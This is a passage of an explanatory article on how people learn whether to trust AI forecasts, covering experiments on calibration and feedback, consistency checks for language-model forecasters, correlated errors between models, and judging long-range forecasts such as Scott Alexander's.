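With the dots, she can count the seven below $350,000 and see that she has about a 14% chance of not covering her costs. The bus experiment suggests that the dots would lead to the best decision if she still has to choose something that depends on the whole spread, such as how much money to keep in reserve. If she only has to decide whether to sign the lease, the experiments with AI predictions suggest that a single percentage would work about as well, as long as she asks for the chance of taking in less than $350,000.

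## What people learn about an AI from seeing outcomes

The restaurant owner has to decide how much to trust the AI's 70% forecast, however it is presented. If she uses the system often, she can compare its forecasts with what happens and adjust her trust. In experiments, people learn quickly this way when results arrive immediately and follow a clear pattern, but the results of real forecasts rarely do either.

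### Learning to read an AI's confidence

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI's answers were right. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was correct and were immediately told whether it was. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could beat chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

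The AI was right half the time in every group, but the link between its confidence and its accuracy differed. With the overconfident AI, for example, people did best if they accepted only answers with confidence above 75%. For a fourth group, Li and Steyvers reversed the link, so that low confidence signaled a right answer.

| AI's confidence | Best rule for accepting its answer | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
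|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with the overconfident and underconfident AIs as with the standard one. A steady bias in an AI's confidence may therefore do little lasting harm to users who get this kind of feedback. The reversed AI was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people failed to learn it, judging no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

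Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of how people translate an AI's stated confidence, $c$, into their own estimate of the chance that it is right, $v$:

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Each logarithm is the log-odds of a probability. Log-odds are 0 when the probability is 50%, positive when it is higher and negative when it is lower. $b$ is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and $w$ is their sensitivity to its confidence. Someone who accepted the AI's stated confidence without adjusting it would have a $b$ of 0 and a $w$ of 1.

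At the start, the average participant had a $b$ of 0.60 and a $w$ of 0.69. A stated confidence of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, so the formula gives 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 ≈ 2.12, which converts back to 89%. The same calculation turns 50% into 65% and 10% into 29%. People initially accepted high confidence almost as stated but didn't fully believe the AI when it expressed doubt, much as they give small probabilities too much weight when they gamble. Individuals varied widely.

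After each trial, the model adjusts $b$ in proportion to how surprising the result was:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha\,(g - v)$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $\alpha$ is the person's learning rate. The model adjusts $w$ similarly. Suppose someone with the average starting values sees the overconfident AI give a wrong answer with 90% confidence. The surprise is 0 − 0.89, and the group's learning rate after such errors was 0.46, so $b$ falls from 0.60 to 0.19. $w$ also drops slightly, so after this one error the person will read a stated confidence of 90% as about 82% and one of 50% as about 55%.

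Over 50 trials, these small steps added up. The average starting values imply that people would accept answers with confidence above about 30%. By the end, people with the overconfident AI accepted only answers with confidence above about 66%, much closer to the best cut-off of 75%.

In the reversed group, people who learned the pattern ended with a $w$ of about −2.15, so they treated high confidence as a bad sign. Those who failed to learn it ended with a $w$ of almost exactly 0. They had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but never began treating it as a bad one. The model is a simplification, and its predictions matched people's choices on 75% of trials.

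### Working with an AI, with and without feedback

Few experiments on AI advice let people learn from seeing outcomes, which may affect what the field has concluded about people working with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 74 papers that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). These effect sizes are Hedges' *g*, a version of Cohen's *d* that corrects for small samples.

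People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people with the AI's help with 69%. On pictures of birds in the same study, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. Someone who consults one of the best AI forecasters about an election is probably in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews, and might do best to adopt its forecast unchanged.

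Most of those studies used older kinds of AI, but newer experiments show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find new experiments on generative AI, such as chatbots, and combine their results. By October 2026, it covered 420 papers. People with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

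In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the original 74 papers and found that in most cases participants had not been able to learn. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no feedback on whether the participant or the AI had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback.

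The difference was clearest in experiments where the AI explained its answers. Without feedback, people using the AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.48), but the interval includes zero, so there may be no benefit. Explanations often raise people's confidence without improving their decisions. Berger and colleagues think feedback lets people check whether an AI that explains itself well is also reliable.

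This evidence is correlational. None of the 74 papers compared the same task with and without feedback, so the experiments that gave feedback may have differed in some other way, such as having tasks that suited people better. Berger and colleagues adjusted for each characteristic that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, and the direction of the result didn't change. But this can't account for differences that nobody recorded. The results for explanations with feedback also come from just four papers, so one unusual experiment could affect them a lot.

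*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) re-examines one of those four, in which people judged the sentiment of beer and Amazon reviews and answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The original researchers found that people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The new analysis suggests that this advantage would carry over to new reviews but not to new LSAT questions. On all 23 items the AI got wrong, people did worse with its help than without it. So even with feedback, people gained mainly by following the AI when it was right, and they were poor at catching its mistakes.

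Only an experiment that gives feedback to some people and not others can show what feedback does. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, did this with 1,511 people, who estimated the chance that couples from a speed-dating event would want a second date. After making each estimate, participants saw an AI's and could revise their own. Some saw explanations of the AI's estimates, and some learned each couple's actual decision before estimating for the next couple.

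In both of the study's experiments, feedback increased the weight people gave to the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations. It reduced their errors by much less, about 0.16 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.05 in the other, where the difference could easily be due to chance. Feedback was also no more useful to people who saw explanations, which counts against the idea that feedback and explanations work best together. But each person's results were based on only ten couples, which may be too few outcomes to learn much from.

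### Could participants have worked out the right answer?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) raise a more basic objection to this research in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that researchers can't call a decision biased unless a perfectly rational person could have worked out a better one from the same information. Of the 39 studies they examined that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions with AI, only 10 gave participants enough information to work out a better decision in at least one version of the experiment.

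They illustrate the problem with an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. An AI with an accuracy of 80% predicts which flights will be late. Participants lose 50 cents whenever they book a late flight or turn down a punctual one, but nobody tells them how common delays are. Suppose the AI correctly identifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it predicts that a certain flight will be late. If half of all flights are late, there is an 80% chance that the AI is right, and people should turn the flight down. If only one flight in ten is late, the chance is just 31%, and they should book it:

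$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.31$$

A participant who doesn't know how common delays are can't tell which of these situations applies, so accepting a wrong answer from the AI isn't evidence of over-reliance. Participants would gradually learn from feedback how often flights are late, but Hullman and colleagues point out that they learn very little from one trial, so an experiment that relies on feedback needs many trials.

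This objection doesn't change Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that, on average, people with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. It does weaken the conclusion that they did worse because they reasoned badly, since many may have lacked the facts. However, people outside the laboratory often lack the same facts. A traveller who asks a chatbot about a flight probably doesn't know how often that route has delays, so these experiments could still be a fair guide to what happens in practice.

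### Why ordinary outcomes teach so little

Each result in the dots experiment was very informative. The distributions Li and Steyvers used imply that when the standard AI stated 70% confidence, it was right more than 99% of the time. The reversed AI was almost always wrong when it stated 70%. Someone who knew these were the only two possibilities could have told them apart after a single trial.

Forecasts of real events are much noisier. Suppose the restaurant owner suspects that events her AI gives an 80% chance happen only 60% of the time. Each time such an event happens, that outcome favours 80% by only four to three, and each time one doesn't, it favours 60% by two to one. On average, she would need about 30 outcomes before the combined evidence favoured one figure by twenty to one.

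*Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) shows how people react to noisy results. In the study, 88 people played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against human opponents, with suggestions from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's play. Always following it would have raised a player's chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2% and lowered the chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%. With two points for a win and one for a draw, that advantage adds less than half a point over five rounds, while luck typically moves a five-round score by almost two points. Yet players who saw more winning suggestions in the first five rounds tended to reject fewer later (a correlation of −0.29). Overall, players rejected half of the suggestions that contradicted their own choice, and scored almost exactly what they would be expected to score without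 the algorithm.

Rare events are even harder to learn from. If an AI gives each of 50 possible disasters a 2% chance, there is a 36% chance that none of them will happen even if its forecasts are perfect. If the true chance of each is only 0.2%, that rises to 90%. A run of 50 without a disaster therefore favours the lower figure by just 2.5 to one, but it may convince people that they can ignore the warnings.

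People see only some of the outcomes, and their own decisions often determine which ones. If a restaurant owner opens a new branch only when the AI gives it at least a 60% chance of success, she will never find out whether the branches it rated at 40% would have done just as well. Acting on a forecast can also change the result. If the AI gives an 80% chance that her kitchen will be short of staff in December, and she hires two more cooks, there may be no shortage. The forecast will then look wrong, even though she may have avoided the shortage because of it.

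Jones and colleagues add that results in everyday life often have several causes. A job application can fail despite good advice, and some personal and political questions never get a clear answer. Other outcomes are years away. In these cases, people are in much the same position as the participants who never learned the correct answers and found good and bad chatbots equally persuasive.

### When a few misses outweigh the rest

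The learning rule in Li and Steyvers' model adjusts by the same relative amount on the fiftieth trial as on the first, so recent results always count for more than older ones. This does little harm in the dots task, because people who have learned the pattern are rarely surprised. But someone who correctly reads a forecast as an 80% chance will still be surprised one time in five, however long they use the system. If people learn from forecasts in the same way, each of those surprises will lower their trust in the AI even though the 80% was correct.

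Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tested how much confident wrong answers reduce people's trust in an AI. People saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with the AI's stated confidence, and bet up to ten cents on whether the answer was right. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could look them up. After ten ordinary answers, one group saw five wrong answers in a row, each with a confidence of at least 70%, followed by 45 ordinary ones. This group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw only ordinary answers. After the five wrong answers, they earned about 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2.

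It was reasonable to trust the AI less at first, because an AI with well-calibrated confidence would have had less than a 1 in 400 chance of making five such misses in a row. But people's bets stayed low through dozens of good answers. The distrust also spread to other subjects, as it did between crops in the farming experiment. For example, when the confident mistakes were only about maths, people also bet less on trivia.

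A single confident miss lowered bets by only about half a cent, which could easily have been due to chance, so this experiment doesn't support the idea that one bad miss destroys trust. But no miss cost anyone more than ten cents. A forecast that costs the restaurant owner her savings would be much harder to forget, and we can't tell from such small bets how she would react.

People may also judge an algorithm's misses more harshly than their own. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, players who had followed the algorithm rejected its next suggestion more often after a draw (28%) or a loss (33%) than after a win (21%). Players who had overruled it did so again about as often after a draw (56%) as after a win (55%), but less often after a loss (39%).

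Feedback can push people too far toward an AI's estimate or away from it. In the speed-dating experiments, feedback raised the share of revised estimates that went beyond the AI's from 8% to 21%, as when someone starts at 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 80%. With feedback, the share that moved away from the AI's estimate also rose, from 3% to 7%. Ahn and colleagues found that people were more likely to move away from the AI's estimate if following the AI had made their previous estimate worse.

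People sometimes react too little to an AI's mistakes. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, but a chatbot that had been wrong on all four earlier questions still persuaded 61% of them on the fifth. They were unsure of their own answers to that question, and the chatbot could make a new argument each time, which may be more vivid than its record of mistakes.

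Memory can distort the record further. Suppose the owner has seen 100 forecasts that each gave an event an 80% chance, and 80 of those events happened. If she remembers all 20 misses but only a quarter of the hits, she will recall 20 of each and conclude that the AI is no better than a coin toss. She could avoid this by writing down every forecast when she gets it, including those she decides not to act on, and comparing them with the results a few dozen at a time.

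## Judging forecasts that will not be settled for years

A written record of forecasts helps only once there are outcomes to compare it with. Scott Alexander's question about whether the rate of colds will halve by 2040 won't be settled for fourteen years, but anyone deciding whether to fund the project has to judge the AI's 7% forecast now. They can check whether the AI's related forecasts fit together, look at nearer events, or ask other forecasters. These checks are more useful for finding bad forecasts than for confirming good ones.

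### Checking whether the numbers fit together

Suppose an AI gives event A a 30% chance, says that B has a 50% chance if A happens, and gives a 25% chance to both happening. At least one of these numbers is wrong, because the chance of both should be the product of the other two:

$$0.30 \times 0.50 = 0.15$$

If the AI had to bet at its own odds, someone could profit from this mistake without knowing anything about A or B. They could sell the AI a ticket for 25 cents that pays $1 if both events happen. They would then spend 15 cents on a bet that pays 50 cents if A happens. If A did happen, they would bet the 50 cents on B, which would pay $1 if B happened too. These bets pay $1 whenever the ticket does, so the seller keeps the other 10 cents whatever happens.

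The check doesn't show which number is wrong. Lowering the chance of A and B together to 15% would make the numbers consistent, but so would raising the chance of A to 50% or the chance of B given A to about 83%.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues ran ten kinds of check on eight language models and scored each failure by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it. One check was whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. A model failed if its error was at least as bad as a total of 110%. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed this check on 58% of questions from forecasting websites.

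The researchers then compared the models' inconsistency with their Brier scores on settled questions. A positive correlation means that less consistent models tended to be less accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting-site questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check (A, B given A, both) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
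| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general exam, for comparison | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Scores on the conditional check correlated well with accuracy, but on news questions the models that did better on the opposites check tended to be less accurate. All ten checks together were only slightly more informative about accuracy than an exam unrelated to forecasting, so much of the link between consistency and accuracy may exist because more capable models do better at most tasks. A second way of measuring inconsistency gave higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. But the study covered few models, and its questions settled within months, so nobody knows whether the link holds for forecasts about 2040.

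Newer systems are still inconsistent. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it separately for the probability of an event and of its opposite. The two should add up to 100%, but the total was typically off by about 22 points. Most models did very well on the simpler checks in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which compare possible outcomes of a single event, such as bitcoin ending 2026 above $200,000 or above $220,000. Anyone checking consistency should ask each question in a new chat, because an AI that can see its earlier answers can calculate a number that fits them.

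The colds forecast is easy to check in this way. FutureSearch's system explained its 7% as a chain of steps that must all succeed, including trials, approval and wide use. Suppose that, in separate chats, it gave a 20% chance of approval in time, a 30% chance of wide use after approval, and a 50% chance that wide use would halve colds. The product is 3%, less than half the original forecast. Either at least one of the numbers is wrong or the chain leaves out another route to fewer colds, such as cleaner indoor air.

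### Why consistent forecasts can still be wrong

Passing a consistency check proves little because so many sets of numbers pass. An AI could pass by giving 30% for A, 50% for B given A, and 15% for both. It could also pass with 90%, 80% and 72%, or with 2%, 10% and 0.2%, though at most one of these three sets can be right.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) uses a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. If no set of bets is certain to profit from a forecaster's probabilities, then those probabilities fit some coherent set of beliefs. Those beliefs don't have to match the world, and Andrews warns that they "could be terrible".

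Someone who answers 50% to every question passes the opposites check and, as Paleka and colleagues note, at least two others. But they fail the conditional check, because a 50% chance of one event and a 50% chance of a second event given the first imply a 25% chance of both, not 50%. This may be one reason the conditional check tracks accuracy better.

Forcing forecasts to be consistent can also make a correct one wrong. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, an AI gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5. These forecasts can't both be right, since anyone who wins by at least 5 points also wins by at least 1. The smallest adjustment that removes the contradiction sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the adjustment moves the first forecast away from the correct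 value.

Adjusting GPT-5.1's forecasts in this way made them perfectly consistent but improved their average Brier score by only 2.8%. Another method, which used a language model with no special training for the job, also produced perfect consistency but made the score 4.0% worse. Averaging ten runs of each question, without trying to make the forecasts consistent, improved the score by 6.6%.

The best method for revising conflicting forecasts was a model trained to read the reasoning behind them first. It improved the score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% without the reasoning. A person who finds a contradiction should therefore read the AI's reasons for each forecast before deciding which to change. Training a model to forecast well doesn't remove every contradiction. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), such training reduced most kinds of inconsistency, one of them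 by 75%, but made inconsistency between forecasts for events and their opposites 46% worse.

### Near-term questions as stand-ins

Questions about the steps towards a distant event will be settled sooner. For example, whether a cold treatment enters large final-stage trials by 2030 will be known ten years before the 2040 deadline for halving colds.

A near-term question helps to settle a disagreement only if the two sides forecast it differently. Suppose an optimist about the project gives those trials a 60% chance of starting by 2030 and a sceptic gives them 20%. If the trials start by then, the result favours the optimist's view by three to one, and someone who had thought the two views equally likely should become 75% confident in the optimist's. If both had said 40%, the result would give no reason to prefer either view.

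The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether near-term accuracy could help with much larger disagreements. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The two groups disagreed strongly about the long-term risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled, and the follow-up appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

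Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate on near-term questions, and the correlations between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on who looks accurate, so a modest link could have gone undetected. Some views of long-term risk may still be better than others, but we can't use this record to decide which to believe.

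Experts did forecast AI progress better than superforecasters. Across four measures, they had given the results that occurred an average chance of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. But superforecasters came closer on some climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts' better record on AI is a reason to listen to them about how quickly AI will advance. It is weaker evidence about whether advanced AI would cause a catastrophe, which depends on further steps that these questions didn't cover.

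Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. This makes a good short-term record a weaker guide to the distant future. A forecaster who always expects little change may do well over three years and very badly over thirty. The same could be true of AI systems, some of which have instructions stating that the world usually changes slowly.

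### What agreement between forecasters shows

FutureSearch's 7% for colds was close to Preseen's 8.8% and the human superforecaster's 5–10%, but their agreement is reassuring only if the three tend to make different mistakes.

Suppose two AI systems each badly misjudge one long-term question in five, and give the same wrong answer whenever they both misjudge a question. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree there is about a 6% chance that they are wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 20%, so the second system's agreement is no extra evidence that the first is right.

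AI systems often learn from much the same text and find the same articles when they search. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini about 568 settled questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That figure overstates how much bias they share, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Even two forecasters who always gave the correct probability would have a correlation of 1. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. Averaging their forecasts would have left a bias of about 11 points.

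*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern on exam questions. On one collection of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

Asking the same AI again is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed hard science questions that models had answered 50 times each. In 77% of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and in nearly half of those cases that answer was wrong.

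Agreement can also be a sign of accuracy. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes research in which more accurate AI forecasts tended to correlate more closely with those of human crowds. But, as with forecasts that match market prices, the correlation could come from copying or from good judgment.

A second opinion is more useful when it comes from a system that tends to make different mistakes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) combined models' forecasts on 113 questions and graded them with Metaculus's Baseline score, which has a maximum of 100. Combining GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding a model trained for forecasting, whose predictions differed more, gained about 2.7 points. These figures are rough, but they suggest that asking two leading chatbots may be little better than asking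 one.

It also helps to know how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends that tests of groups of AI agents report this overlap. Someone checking the forecasts about colds could compare the sources each system cites. If both rely on the same few articles, their agreement mainly shows that they read those articles in the same way.

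Agreeing on a low number here doesn't take much knowledge, since anyone who knows that ambitious medical projects usually fail might also say something below 10%. The difference between 5% and 10% could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to fund the project, because the project is twice as likely to succeed at 10%.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

When outcomes come too late to be used for scoring, organizers can still reward forecasters for effort. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting skilled forecasters into two groups and scoring each person on how well they predict the other group's median forecast. Someone who expects the other group to research a question carefully has a reason to do the same.

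Researchers tested whether rewarding people for matching a panel of superforecasters works as well as rewarding them for accuracy, using questions that would soon have answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten figures for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. Some competed for bonuses by being accurate, some by matching the panel, and the rest had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, where lower is better, the typical scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the panel-matching group and −0.34 for the rest. People who tried to match the panel were about as accurate as people who tried to match reality, but did slightly worse on a second measure that used their full range of estimates.

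This doesn't show that the method works for 2040. Forecasters can look up current oil prices, which are a good guide to prices three weeks later, but they have no equally good starting point for forecasting colds in 2040. If the whole panel shares a bias, forecasts with that bias score well. A forecaster who knows something the others don't may leave it out, and forecasters can collude or settle on an easy answer.

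These problems could be worse with AI, since two copies of one model might match each other almost perfectly without doing any research. Mixing people and several different systems on a panel would make this harder. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who support the method, acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that its gains might be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead. Organizers should therefore keep the forecasts and score them against the outcomes once those are known.

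### When to discount a forecast outside the tested domain

Alexander also asked the AI systems about a treaty between the US and China to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen gave it 2.2%. These forecasts were unwelcome because his movement had put a lot of money and energy into achieving such a treaty.

He discounted both forecasts. In the Astral Codex Ten post, he argues that forecasters have proved themselves on questions such as who will win the next election, but that we have less evidence about how well they predict long-term, society-wide and very strange events. He adds that AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. But he admits that it's "a bad look" to complain that other people won't trust AI forecasters and then reject them the first time they seriously challenge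 his own views.

His reason is fair, and the 2022 tournament gives it some support. But the experts' advantage there was in predicting what AI would be able to do. A treaty also depends on diplomacy between rival governments, which is closer to the questions forecasters have answered well. The objection that forecasters haven't been tested on distant, unprecedented events would also apply to forecasts about halving the rate of colds by 2040, but Alexander raised it only against the treaty forecasts.

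Alexander's worry about his motives doesn't settle whether the discount was right, because a convenient reason can still be correct. It is easier to test whether someone applies a reason evenly. Before asking for any forecasts, Alexander could have written down that he would give AI systems half their usual weight on events more than five years away or without a close precedent. That rule would have covered the colds forecasts too, and it would have applied equally if the systems had given the treaty a 60% chance. Someone who thinks of a reason for a discount only after seeing the forecast can at least ask whether they would have raised it against a forecast they liked.

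The rule must also specify the size of the discount. Suppose Alexander had previously given the treaty a 10% chance and would normally have adopted the systems' average of 1.6%. Giving that average half the weight would lower his estimate to about 6%, while ignoring it would leave his estimate at 10%. He should also decide what evidence would end the exclusion, such as two years of accurate AI forecasts about negotiations between the US and China.

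It is hard to tell from one case why a person discounted a forecast, but a record of many cases can show a pattern. If someone discounts nine of ten unwelcome forecasts but only one of ten similar welcome ones, the domain is probably not the real reason.

Supporters of the treaty may not need to dispute the forecast, because whether their campaign is worthwhile depends on how much it raises the chance of a treaty and how much good the treaty would do. Raising the chance from 1% to 1.5% is worth as much as raising it from 40% to 40.5%.
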